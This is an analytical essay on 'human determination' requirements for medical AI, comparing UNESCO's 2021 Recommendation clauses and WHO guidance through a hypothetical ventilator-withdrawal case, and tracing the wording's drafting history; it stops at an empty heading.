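# Human determination in medical decisions: what non-binding AI instruments require and how to apply them

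## What human determination means and why instruments require it

In medicine, human determination is the requirement that a person make the final decision about a patient's care, however much a computer system contributed to it. Many international and professional texts on artificial intelligence (AI) include this requirement. Some apply it to every diagnosis and treatment, others only to decisions on which a life may depend. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes UNESCO's (2021) recommendation on the ethics of AI as providing that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI ..." Most of these texts are not legally binding, and they leave much undefined.

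### A patient on a ventilator

Suppose a woman of 70 has been on a ventilator for two weeks after a severe brain injury. She cannot speak and left no written instructions. A prognostic system estimates from her record that her chance of a meaningful recovery is very low, and it recommends withdrawing ventilation. If the hospital follows that recommendation, she will probably die. The question is who decides whether to follow it.

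The patient is hypothetical, but a related tool exists in Amsterdam. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. Thirty-six intensive-care doctors from two hospitals each reviewed 25 invented patients and chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. A regression model estimated how much each of twelve criteria had influenced their choices. Age, the values of the patient or family, expected heart and lung impairment, and frailty had the most influence. A doctor who enters a new patient's details sees what percentage of colleagues would choose each option, and green and red shading shows the direction of each criterion's influence. In the published example, 9% would continue treatment.

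That figure is a forecast of what colleagues would do, not of how the patient will fare, but a doctor may feel much the same pressure from either. Thoral and colleagues, four of whom own, co-founded or work for the company behind the technology, concede that the tool may reinforce majority opinion. They think showing percentages instead of advice partly offsets this, and they insist that the tool does not replace clinical judgement.

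Who makes the decision varies from place to place, and it is not always the doctor. Dutch law lets doctors withdraw treatment that the practising physician considers futile, and many guidelines call for a team meeting and a family conference first. A table in *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* lists the intensivist, family and friends as decision-makers in Australia for a patient without capacity. A clause that requires only that "a human" decide excludes the machine but does not specify which of these people should decide.

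### The terms

Most clauses on human determination belong to soft law, which states norms without being legally binding. Soft law includes recommendations, guidance, declarations and professional statements. Hard law consists of binding treaties, statutes and regulations. If a hospital let the prognostic system end ventilation by itself, it would go against UNESCO's recommendation. Nobody could penalize the hospital under the recommendation alone, but a statute on consent to treatment might allow a penalty.

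Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, from case-by-case review to public supervision. A hospital committee that reads monthly figures on the system's errors exercises oversight, even if no one has looked at this woman's case. Human determination is narrower because it requires a person to make the decision about her.

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. A system is autonomous if its output takes clinical effect without a person approving that case, so a system with a human on the loop is still autonomous in this sense.

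| Arrangement | What happens to the patient | Does a human determine the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system, nobody watching | The output starts the withdrawal | No |
| Human on the loop | Withdrawal begins at a set hour unless the duty doctor stops it | Only if the doctor steps in |
| Human in the loop | Nothing happens until a doctor approves | In form, yes; in substance, only if the doctor weighs the case |
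| Human determination | The people responsible reach their own decision, with the output as one piece of evidence | Yes |

The third row causes most of the trouble in practice. A doctor who approves forty outputs in an hour is in the loop for each one but may not have decided anything. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) argues that having a human in the loop is not enough, a point it takes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "in the loop" specifies little about how much control the person exercises or what options and information they have. One sign of a real decision is that the doctor could have issued an override, which is a decision that departs from the system's output.

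The form of the output matters too. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to grade such devices along two axes, one running from purely informational output to fully autonomous action and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. Under this scheme, a bare risk score differs from a strongly worded recommendation to act. The doctor is still involved whether the output is "9% of colleagues would continue" or "withdraw ventilation", but the second leaves less for the doctor to decide.

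A life-and-death decision is one on which a person's survival may depend. Most instruments use the phrase without defining it. Withdrawing ventilation clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether choosing the order in which a radiologist reads scans does.

### Four reasons for the principle

The health literature on "meaningful human control" often gives no reason why a human should decide. Hille and colleagues reviewed 42 health-related texts and found 168 passages that used the idea, 124 of which gave no purpose for it. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, regards this as the basic fault in the debate, because the purpose determines which person should have control and at what point. She lists five purposes. One is to maintain public trust through the appearance of control, which an instrument could hardly give openly as a reason. The other four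 correspond fairly closely to the reasons people offer in medicine.

Human dignity is the most general of these. Its premise is that a person is wronged when a machine decides whether she lives, even if it decides correctly. Davidovic finds the strictest form of the argument in the debate on weapons, where on most accounts dignity requires a human to be the last link before a death. She allows that the argument may extend to end-of-life decisions. An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2025) doubted that we would ever want to "give away our humanity in making decisions of high consequence". Not everyone will accept the premise. Suppose the woman on the ventilator had said, while well, that she trusted a good algorithm more than a tired doctor. Respect for her dignity might then seem to favour the algorithm, unless dignity is something she cannot waive.

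Another argument for human determination is that somebody must answer for the decision and a machine cannot. Davidovic distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which this argument often conflates. Accountability may require only that we can find out why the outcome was A and not B, and software that explains outputs can sometimes make that possible. Responsibility requires a person or an institution, but not necessarily the person at the bedside. Under a rule of strict liability, the system's owner could have to answer for its failures even if no doctor decided anything. The argument therefore supports human determination only if we add that someone should bear moral responsibility for the patient's death, and that nobody can bear it without grounds for a justified belief about the case. Intensive-care doctors have a similar practical worry. Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues (2026),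 writing for the ethics committee of the Italian intensive-care society in *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes*, say that clinicians keep responsibility even when an AI system errs. They want explicit lines of accountability so that responsibility does not shift to an opaque system.

A reason for human determination that is more particular to medicine is that the medical facts often do not settle the right choice, which also depends on what the patient wants from the rest of her life. James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, both physicians, give an example in the Los Angeles Times. An AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The software had made no medical error, but a conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring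 suited those aims better. (Weinstein works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems, so the argument does not come from an opponent of the technology.) May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, makes a similar point about ventilators in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*. Intensive-care scores already routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90%, and she doubts that AI would add much, because withdrawal follows from the patient's known wishes or from the family's gradual understanding that there is little hope.

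One objection is that a machine could take values into account. The Amsterdam tool does so to a limited extent by having the doctor enter whether future physical disability is "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable" to the patient or family. Others have proposed using AI to reconstruct an incapacitated patient's wishes from recorded consultations or online activity. Furlan and colleagues reject that proposal in its current form, partly because preferences about life support shift over time and people facing a real illness often choose differently from what they said in the abstract. The objection still has some force against the usual argument, because doctors do not automatically speak for patients either. Thoral and colleagues cite similar choice experiments in which the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. Values are therefore a reason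 for the patient or her representative to shape the decision, which a doctor deciding alone does not guarantee.

The remaining reason is that a human can correct the machine's errors. It rests on the empirical premise that a human and a machine together do better than the machine alone. In the ventilator case, the specific error to fear is undue pessimism about recovery. According to the scoping review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, doctors often withdraw treatment within days of a severe brain injury, when prognosis is least certain, and several of the studies it covers warn that a pessimistic forecast can then cause the death it predicted. If a model were trained on such records, those deaths would make its forecasts too pessimistic. The Neurocritical Care Society, a professional body, recommends waiting at least 72 hours. In one study in the review, 14.5%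 of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. A careful doctor might know this and discount the machine's output. But the pessimism in the records came from doctors, and Davidovic also notes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Even if an AI system's prognoses were better than any doctor's, dignity, responsibility and the patient's values would still support a human decision. Error correction would count against letting the doctor override the system, since overrides would on average make matters worse. Davidovic accepts this consequence and holds that, where safety is the purpose, evidence about what works should alone settle whether the human is the final decider, an overseer, or someone who only controls whether the hospital deploys the system.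 The possibility of a more accurate system is not remote, given that Weinstein and Gurel themselves allow that AI may have more medical knowledge than any individual physician. A hospital that shows its system outperforms its doctors has therefore answered only the error-correction argument for human determination.

### Where the principle comes from

The medical clauses draw on two older debates, one of which concerns data protection in Europe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Read literally, the word "solely" means that this right doesn't cover a decision that includes a token human step. Much of the later discussion of "meaningful" control is an attempt to close that gap.

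The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recount how campaigners and 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Writers on health then took up the term, and more than 80% of the texts in the review by Hille and colleagues date from 2019 or later. The weapons debate has not yet produced a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to make it binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed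 the plan.

The idea only partly carries over to medicine. Hille and colleagues observe that individual preferences matter in medicine, unlike in the targeting of weapons, and that failure to act often has severe consequences for the patient. A weapon does not fire if no human approves the strike, but a ventilator keeps running if no human decides about it, which the patient may not have wanted.

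### How far clinical AI has spread

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, followed by cardiology with 154. None of the devices uses generative AI. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026) points out that the number of authorisations does not show how many devices clinicians use. The list is not comprehensive, and it also omits software that falls outside device regulation.

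Anyone who justifies a clause by the need to correct errors has little evidence about these devices to draw on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most devices reach the market by a route that requires equivalence to an existing product but no new clinical trial. The FDA has begun to look at how devices perform once they are on the market. On 3 December 2026, the non-profit device tester ECRI (2026) announced a contract to track AI-enabled devices' performance in US hospitals.

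### The work of applying a clause

Someone who has to apply a clause on human determination to a case like the ventilated patient's has seven tasks, best taken in this order:

1. Read the wording closely, starting with UNESCO's, to see which decisions it covers and whether it demands a human decision or only oversight.
2. Compare it with the guidance of the World Health Organization and with other international declarations, which may ask for more or less.
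3. Find out which human must decide, for which the medical profession's own rules are the main source.
4. Locate the national guidance that applies to the hospital and compare it with the international texts.
5. Test the clause on clinical cases, including ones where nobody has time to deliberate.
6. Establish what legal weight the clause has, alone and alongside binding law.
7. Check, from records and from the way people work, that a human really decided.

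## How to read a clause: UNESCO's three formulations

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* deals with human decisions in three places that do not match. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text on 23 November 2021. Most of its 141 numbered paragraphs do not concern medicine. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute picked out a sentence from paragraph 36 for its summary, on not ceding life-and-death decisions. Anyone relying on that sentence alone would miss a broader rule in paragraph 26 and a rule specifically for health care in paragraph 123(e).

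Paragraph 26 covers whether to use an AI system and which method to use. It sets three conditions: proportionality to a legitimate aim, respect for human rights and a sound scientific basis. It adds that "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" or which "may involve life and death decisions".

Paragraph 36 first says that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and may cede control "in limited contexts". It ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Paragraph 123(e), part of a list on regulating AI in health care, says that states should ensure that the "final decision of diagnosis and treatment are taken always by humans", though AI may assist.

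Six questions show how the three formulations differ. They work equally well on any similar clause, whether in a ministry's guidance or a hospital's policy.

| Question | Paragraph 26 | Paragraph 36 | Paragraph 123(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | States and all "AI actors" | States and all "AI actors" | States, as regulators |
| Which decisions trigger it? | Irreversible, hard to reverse, or possibly life-and-death | Life-and-death | All diagnosis and treatment |
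| What must the human do? | Make the final determination | Not cede the decision | Make the final decision |
| How strong is the verb? | "should apply" | "should not be ceded" | "should pay particular attention" |
| What exceptions does it allow? | None stated | Some, unlisted ("As a rule") | None ("always") |
| Who answers for the result? | Not stated | Humans, ultimately | Not stated |

### Addressee and trigger

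Under paragraph 4, the Recommendation is addressed to member states but also gives ethical guidance to all AI actors. Paragraph 2 defines AI actors as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life cycle, from researchers and companies to end-users. A hospital that runs a prognostic system is therefore an AI actor, and the doctor who reads the prognosis probably is too. Under paragraph 9, all AI actors should respect the principles, which include paragraphs 26 and 36. The family of the woman on the ventilator could cite either paragraph directly to the hospital.

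They would have more difficulty with paragraph 123(e). It belongs to the policy areas, and its opening words address member states as regulators. If a country has no rule on who makes the final decision about treatment, the government has fallen short of 123(e), not the hospital. Paragraph 135 helps a little, since it expects all stakeholders to take "all feasible steps" to give effect to the policy recommendations. But a complaint against the hospital under 123(e) has to rely on paragraph 135 as well, unlike a complaint under paragraph 26.

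Paragraph 36 applies only to life-and-death decisions, which the Recommendation does not define. Paragraph 26 is broader. It also applies when a decision might be one of life and death, and it covers irreversible harm short of death, such as an amputation. However, it refers to decisions "understood to have" an irreversible impact without specifying whose understanding counts. A manager who buys software to sort referrals may regard it as a filing tool, while a patient whose cancer referral it puts last would regard the impact as irreversible.

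Paragraph 123(e) has no severity condition, so a human should make even a minor treatment decision, such as choosing an ointment for eczema. But it covers only diagnosis and treatment, whereas paragraphs 26 and 36 also cover other kinds of decision. Deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment, even if somebody dies as a result, so only paragraphs 26 and 36 would apply. All three paragraphs apply to withdrawing ventilation.

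### What the human must do

The Recommendation does not define "determination". Paragraph 29 applies the word to machines when it calls for a remedy against "biased algorithmic determination", so the word alone seems to mean only settling an outcome. Paragraph 26 adds that a human should settle the outcome and should do so last.

Paragraph 36 is looser, because it only forbids handing the decision over and leaves open how much a person must do to keep it. A doctor who approves forty outputs in an hour has not formally ceded the decision. Paragraph 123(e) returns to a positive requirement, a final decision by humans, and adds "human care", which the other two lack. The wording is awkward, since care is not "taken" in this sense, but it probably means that people should also look after the patient. That would fit paragraph 121, under which states should ensure that those involved in health-care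 AI consider a patient's relationships with family and staff. A ward where machines did all the nursing and a doctor signed each treatment order could comply with paragraph 26 but not with 123(e).

None of UNESCO's three formulations specifies which human should decide, or how much time, information and training that person should have.

Final determination is easy to confuse with human oversight and with access to a human on request. Paragraph 35 explains that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, so it need not involve a decision about any patient. Under paragraph 38, a person whose rights a decision affects should be able to learn the reasons and put her case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Under paragraph 127, users should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for human intervention. Access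 on request can help a patient whose referral was refused but not one who has died, which is a good reason to read "final" in paragraph 26 as requiring a human decision before the output takes effect.

### The verb, and where "always" sits

"Should" is the main verb in all three paragraphs. House style cannot explain this choice, because the drafters used stronger words nearby. In paragraph 26 itself, the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights", and paragraph 25 has a "shall". The resolution at the front of the Recommendation also calls for states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis".

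"Always" is the strongest word in any of the three, and people can easily quote it without the words that govern it. Paragraph 123 opens by providing that member states "should pay particular attention" when they regulate AI for prediction, detection and treatment. It then lists six ways of doing so:

- oversight to reduce bias;
- a place for professionals and patients in the team that develops the algorithm;
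- attention to privacy;
- informed consent to the use of data;
- human care and a human final decision;
- review by a research ethics committee before clinical use, where necessary.

The sentence recommends that states pay attention to six things, and the word "always" is part of one of them.

How much this weakens the clause depends on the word "by". On a lenient interpretation, the six items are topics for a regulator to bear in mind. On a stricter one, a state gives the recommended attention *by ensuring* that humans make the final decision, so a state whose rules let software prescribe on its own has not followed the recommendation. The stricter interpretation fits the grammar better and explains why "where necessary" qualifies ethics review but not the human decision. Even so, the wording is softer than "Member States should ensure", the direct form used in paragraph 127 on letting people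 know when they are dealing with a machine. The drafters could have used that form here. Citing "always by humans" as UNESCO's rule for doctors omits that the paragraph is addressed to states and recommends that they pay attention.

### Exceptions, and paragraph 11

Paragraphs 26 and 123(e) state no exceptions. Paragraph 123(e) acknowledges that AI can assist, but this does not change who makes the decision. Paragraph 36 plainly allows for exceptions to its rule on life-and-death decisions, but it gives no list, no criterion and no procedure for approving one. The sentence before that rule suggests, at most, that efficacy may be a reason to cede control, that the context should be limited, and that people must make the choice.

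Paragraph 11 is a more general source of exceptions. It recognises that values and principles may come into tension in practice and calls for a contextual assessment that considers proportionality and complies with human rights. Any limitation on those rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. In medicine, the most likely tension is between human determination and the prevention of harm. Under paragraph 121, states should try to use effective AI to protect the right to life, and a rule that makes a patient wait for a doctor could undermine that aim.

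So paragraph 11 permits some weighing, but the method it describes involves a broad range of stakeholders, social dialogue, ethical deliberation and impact assessment, all of which take weeks at least. A hospital can do this before it installs a system, but a doctor alone on a night shift cannot. The paragraph therefore gives much stronger support to an exception that an institution has worked out and recorded in advance than to one improvised at the bedside. Using paragraph 11 against 123(e) also raises a technical difficulty, because paragraph 11 concerns tensions between values and principles, and 123(e) is a policy action. This probably doesn't defeat the argument, since paragraph 48 describes the policy actions as putting those values and principles into operation.

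### Who answers for the result

The Recommendation is firmer on responsibility than on decisions. Under paragraph 35, states should make sure that, at any stage of a system's life, it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to physical persons or "existing legal entities". Paragraph 42 divides responsibility among AI actors according to their roles, so a manufacturer, a hospital and a doctor might each bear part of it.

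Under paragraph 68, AI systems should not have legal personality, and ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons". Legislatures give companies legal personality so that they can own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own name. If a legislature gave it to an AI system, the system would become a legal entity, and its maker and owner could say it was responsible when something went wrong. The word "existing" in paragraph 35 already counts against this, and paragraph 68 rules it out expressly.

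That "must always" is stronger than anything in the three clauses on who decides, but it secures responsibility rather than a human decision. A hospital company could let the prognostic system end ventilation by itself and accept full liability for every death. It would satisfy paragraphs 35, 42 and 68 but go against paragraph 26. As Davidovic points out about strict liability, somebody can answer for a decision that nobody made. A reader should therefore not assume that a strong responsibility clause in another instrument also requires a human decision.

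The paragraphs also have a smaller mismatch over who can be responsible. Paragraph 36 refers to "ultimate human responsibility", but paragraphs 35 and 68 allow responsibility to rest with a legal person, which can be a hospital company rather than a human being. A family that wants a named doctor to answer for a decision could cite paragraph 36, while a hospital that prefers to answer as an institution could cite paragraph 35.

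### Can the three texts be reconciled?

Paragraph 140 directs readers to understand the Recommendation as a whole and to treat its values and principles as complementary, so we should look for an interpretation on which all three clauses hold. This is easy for the woman on the ventilator, because her doctors have days to decide, nothing forces them to hand the decision over, and all three paragraphs leave it with people. It is harder for treatment that has to start before anyone could decide, such as a shock from an implanted device when the heart falls into a lethal rhythm. Paragraph 36 seems to allow such treatment, but paragraph 26 does not, at least on its face, and paragraph 123(e) contains the word "always".

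One possible answer is that a human did decide, but earlier, when a cardiologist chose the device for this patient and set the conditions under which it fires. On this view, the choice to cede control is the final human determination, and because a human made it, paragraph 123(e) is also satisfied. Paragraph 36 gives this view some support, because it provides that the decision to cede control "remains that of humans".

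Without a limit, however, this interpretation would allow too much. A hospital board could vote once to let the prognostic system end ventilation for every patient whose score fell below a threshold, and a human would then have "determined" each of those deaths, some of them years before the patient fell ill. The sentence that begins "As a rule" would forbid nothing, because any system that somebody had chosen to switch on would comply with it. The interpretation is tenable only if the earlier decision was about the particular patient and about circumstances narrow enough for the person deciding to foresee what the device would do. That limit seems sensible, but the reader has to add it. The closest wording in the Recommendation is "limited contexts".

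Lawyers would instead apply the maxim that a specific rule displaces a general one. Paragraph 123(e) would then govern diagnosis and treatment without exception, and the exceptions in paragraph 36 would apply only in other fields, such as automatic braking in cars. This reading gives "always" its literal meaning, but it rules out the implanted device, which can hardly have been the aim of a chapter on improving health. It also leaves paragraphs 26 and 36 in conflict over the car, since both are general rules that apply to it.

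Paragraphs 26 and 36 are probably best read as stating a single default on life-and-death decisions, with exceptions that neither one lists. "Should" ordinarily states a default, and paragraph 11 already allows for conflicts between principles, so "As a rule" in paragraph 36 may only spell out what "should" implied in paragraph 26. Paragraph 26 would then be less strict than it looks. This reading does not extend to 123(e), because "always" excludes the exceptions that a default leaves open.

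The three texts are therefore consistent except on treatment that cannot wait for a person to decide. The word "always" does not already allow such treatment. A regulator who wants to permit it would do better to write into the national rule that a clinician's earlier decision about that patient counts as the human decision, state how narrow the circumstances must be, and give the reasons that paragraph 11 calls for.

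### How the wording changed

The drafts explain part of the mismatch, because the three passages did not arrive together.

| Passage | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of AI method (now paragraph 26) | Nothing on life and death | Final human determination in scenarios "that involve life and death decisions" | Adds impacts that are irreversible or hard to reverse; "involve" becomes "may involve" |
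| Ceding control (now paragraph 36) | Humans "would have to share control" | Humans "would have to rely" on AI | Humans "would choose to rely" on AI; adds the "As a rule" sentence |
| Health (now paragraph 123(e)) | No health chapter | Final decision "taken by humans" | Final decision "taken always by humans" |

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, who worked online for six weeks to produce the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). The draft set conditions for choosing an AI method but had no clause on life-and-death decisions. It mentioned health care only in passing, for instance as a field in which AI might assist development. It did not say who should decide on a patient's treatment, but it already ruled out legal personality for AI systems and required that responsibility lie with a natural or legal person.

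A public consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, then added the life-and-death clause and a chapter on health. The draft's introduction attributes the revision to the feedback in general, without linking either addition to a particular comment.

Forty-eight member states and two observers then sent comments, which the secretariat worked into a revised draft. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) went out to member states with that draft in March 2021. The life-and-death clause had not changed by then. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a comment by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, still quoted the September 2020 wording on 30 April. The wider trigger therefore came out of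 the negotiations between governments that spring. Both it and the "As a rule" sentence appear in the text that UNESCO (2021) issued in June. "Always" entered the health paragraph at some point between September 2020 and June 2021.

Most of these changes tightened the text. In the two earlier drafts, people might have to rely on a machine for reasons of efficacy, whereas in the final version they choose to, which makes it harder for a hospital to claim that it had no alternative. Paragraph 11 changed in a similar direction. In September 2020 it referred to "inevitable trade-offs" among principles. By June 2021 it stated only that there "may be tensions", and it set stricter conditions on any limitation of human rights. The "As a rule" sentence is an exception. It brought life-and-death decisions into paragraph 36 for the first time, but it also introduced the only open hint that a machine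 might sometimes make them.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records no debate on the life-and-death clause, on "As a rule" or on "always", so the official record does not show what the negotiators had in mind. The report describes two formal sessions and, between them, twelve days of consultations on paragraphs 26 to 134, with over 300 amendments. States argued about which grounds of discrimination to list, whether access to information is a right, protection for whistle-blowers, the term "gender diversity", and whether human rights take precedence over local customs. Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" included, though several other states thought this was already implied.

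Nobody can cite the rapporteur's report as evidence of which exceptions "As a rule" was supposed to cover. Its silence does not prove that everyone agreed, either. The rapporteur mentions long debates on complex paragraphs without identifying all of them, and much of the report consists of reservations that states asked her to note.

The only recorded discussion that bears on human determination was about legal personality for AI systems. There was a strong consensus for keeping the ban in paragraph 68 to uphold "the principle of human oversight and determination". Japan commented that it was important to leave the subject open, because there was no international consensus on it and it might become relevant in the future. The ban stayed, but Japan's comment is a reason not to present the question as settled among all governments.

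The General Conference adopted the draft essentially unchanged in November. Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments, but many countries welcomed the draft, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省).

### Is the trigger too narrow?

GPD objected in April 2021 that life-and-death decisions were "a very narrow set of circumstances" in which to require human determination. It proposed requiring human determination, or at least making it available, whenever an AI system makes a decision with a serious impact on someone's human rights, such as sentencing a convicted offender. For less serious decisions, GPD accepted that human determination might not always be feasible and wanted oversight and accountability instead.

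A prison sentence is not a life-and-death decision in most countries, yet few people would want software to have the final say on it. The case for a narrow trigger is mainly practical. A rule that covers every serious decision requires many human decisions, and if there are too few people to make them properly, they will probably approve the software's recommendations at a glance.

The final text partly met the objection. It extended paragraph 26 to irreversible and hard-to-reverse impacts, which would plausibly cover a prison sentence, since nobody can give back the years. Paragraph 63, on the courts, calls only for "the principle of human oversight" when judges use AI, so any requirement for a human determination there has to come from paragraph 26. The final text also added two provisions absent from the September draft: the right to put one's case to a member of staff (paragraph 38) and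 the option of requesting human intervention (paragraph 127). Together they come fairly close to GPD's fallback of making a human available.

However, the negotiators did not adopt GPD's test, which was how seriously a decision affects a person's rights. The test in paragraph 26 is whether someone can undo the impact. In a second article, also called *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD welcomed the "As a rule" sentence in August as less restrictive but found it too weak. GPD wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights. Its choice of sentence is surprising, because "As a rule" does not widen the trigger. The change in paragraph 26 did, but GPD does not mention that change when it discusses human determination.

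The objection has less force in medicine because paragraph 123(e) covers every diagnosis and treatment, including many that would not meet GPD's own threshold. But the objection still applies to decisions surrounding treatment. If an insurer's software rejects a claim for a stroke patient's rehabilitation, that is neither a diagnosis nor, strictly, a treatment decision. The insurer will deny that paragraph 26 applies because an appeal can reverse the rejection, even though the patient may lose months in which she could have learned to walk again. Unless she can show that losing those months makes the harm irreversible, her main recourse in the Recommendation is paragraph 38, which lets her complain to a human after the software has decided.

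## What World Health Organization guidance and other international declarations ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance dealing only with AI in health five months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, republished the guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in 2022. Twenty-one outside experts reached consensus on its six ethical principles. They included Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of the philosophical paper on meaningful human control. UNESCO sent an observer.

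The principle that matters most here is the first, on protecting autonomy. It provides that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The six questions from the UNESCO comparison give these answers:

| Question | WHO's autonomy principle |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Clinicians, developers, administrators, health authorities and governments |
| Which decisions trigger it? | All medical decisions, and the running of health systems |
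| What must the human do? | Remain in "full control", with the power to override |
| How strong is the verb? | "should" |
| What exceptions does it allow? | None stated, though WHO expects its principles to need balancing |
| Who answers for the result? | Manufacturers, institutions and clinical users, under a separate principle |

### Full control and the power to override

None of the six principles singles out life-and-death decisions, but the autonomy principle covers them because it applies to every medical decision. It is also broader than UNESCO's health paragraph because it adds control of "health-care systems", which would include the allocation of intensive-care beds. The later chapter on autonomous decision-making is also relevant to disputes about such allocation. It has separate sections on the loss of human control in clinical care and on the use of AI to allocate resources.

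It is harder to establish what "full control" requires, because WHO's text does not use the phrase "final decision" here and some of its wording assumes that machines will make decisions. The principle opens by acknowledging that adopting AI may transfer decisions to machines, and in some cases already has. It does not forbid this, but it requires that any extension of machine autonomy not undermine human autonomy. It also aims to ensure that a clinician "can override decisions made by AI systems", which presupposes that those systems make decisions. The introduction to the principles allows for health workers delegating to AI "clinical tasks that were once reserved for humans", and calls for programmers to accept the same ethical duties as health workers.

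One could therefore read the principle as satisfied by a human on the loop, such as a duty doctor who can cancel a scheduled withdrawal of ventilation. But if an emergency keeps her in another room past the set hour, the patient dies on the system's decision, and it would be strange to say the doctor had full control of it. A better argument for the stricter reading is that the text requires developers to design AI systems "to assist humans", whether providers or patients, "in making informed decisions". On that wording, the human makes the decision with the system's help, so the power to override is a minimum safeguard and not a substitute for deciding.

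### How much human discretion, and when

WHO lets human oversight depend on the risks of the system, provided that it is always "meaningful". This is the largest difference from UNESCO's health paragraph, in which the final decision is "always" human whatever the stakes. WHO suggests three things that a hospital or developer could do in practice:

- decide whether to use an AI system at all for a particular health-care decision;
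- vary the level of human discretion and decision-making;
- build systems that rank several options instead of producing a single one.

The last of these proposals, to rank the options, is modest but can change how a doctor sees the decision. A prognostic system that outputs only "withdraw ventilation" leaves her to agree or disagree, whereas a list with a trial week in second place shows her that she has a choice. The Amsterdam tool does something similar by showing what share of colleagues would pick each of three options. A tired doctor may still read only the first option in a ranking.

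Varying human discretion with risk is more troublesome, because the principle does not specify who grades the risk or where the thresholds lie. A product's manufacturer and a hospital short of doctors both have an interest in a low grade. If a low grade means that a nurse glances at a batch of outputs once a day, whoever assigns the grade in effect decides how much human judgement each patient gets. This suggests that a hospital should treat the grading itself as a decision that needs a named person and a record, although WHO does not state this in the principle.

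This sliding scale is in some tension with "full control of medical decisions", which sounds absolute. The two are compatible if a person always has control but the work this takes varies with the decision. Renewing a prescription for eczema cream may need only a quick look from someone who could refuse it, while withdrawing a ventilator needs someone to go through the evidence, the family's account of the patient and the alternatives. This is an interpretation, but I can see no other under which both sentences hold.

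WHO also wants oversight to include "monitoring of human values and moral considerations". The phrase is unclear, but it probably means that somebody should check whether the system's outputs fit what people care about. In the ventilator case, a model may count survival with severe disability as a bad outcome because the doctors who labelled its data did, so somebody has to ask whether the woman would have agreed.

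### What "reversible" refers to

The autonomy principle ends its list of safeguards with the aim of restricting machine autonomy and making it "intrinsically reversible". Here, "reversible" refers to people's ability to take back control from the machine, whereas the trigger in UNESCO's paragraph 26, "irreversible or difficult to reverse", concerns the impact on the patient. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls used WHO's phrase in a 2019 framework of principles for AI, giving the example of a pilot who turns off the autopilot and regains full control of the aircraft.

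A hospital can satisfy the WHO wording and still do irreversible harm. If it lets the prognostic system act by itself but keeps a switch that returns every decision to the doctors, the system's autonomy is reversible, but patients may die before anyone uses the switch. UNESCO's paragraph 26 is therefore more useful in a dispute over an irreversible outcome. The WHO wording is more useful against a hospital that has let its staff lose the ability to work without the system, because nobody there could take back control.

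### The patient's part

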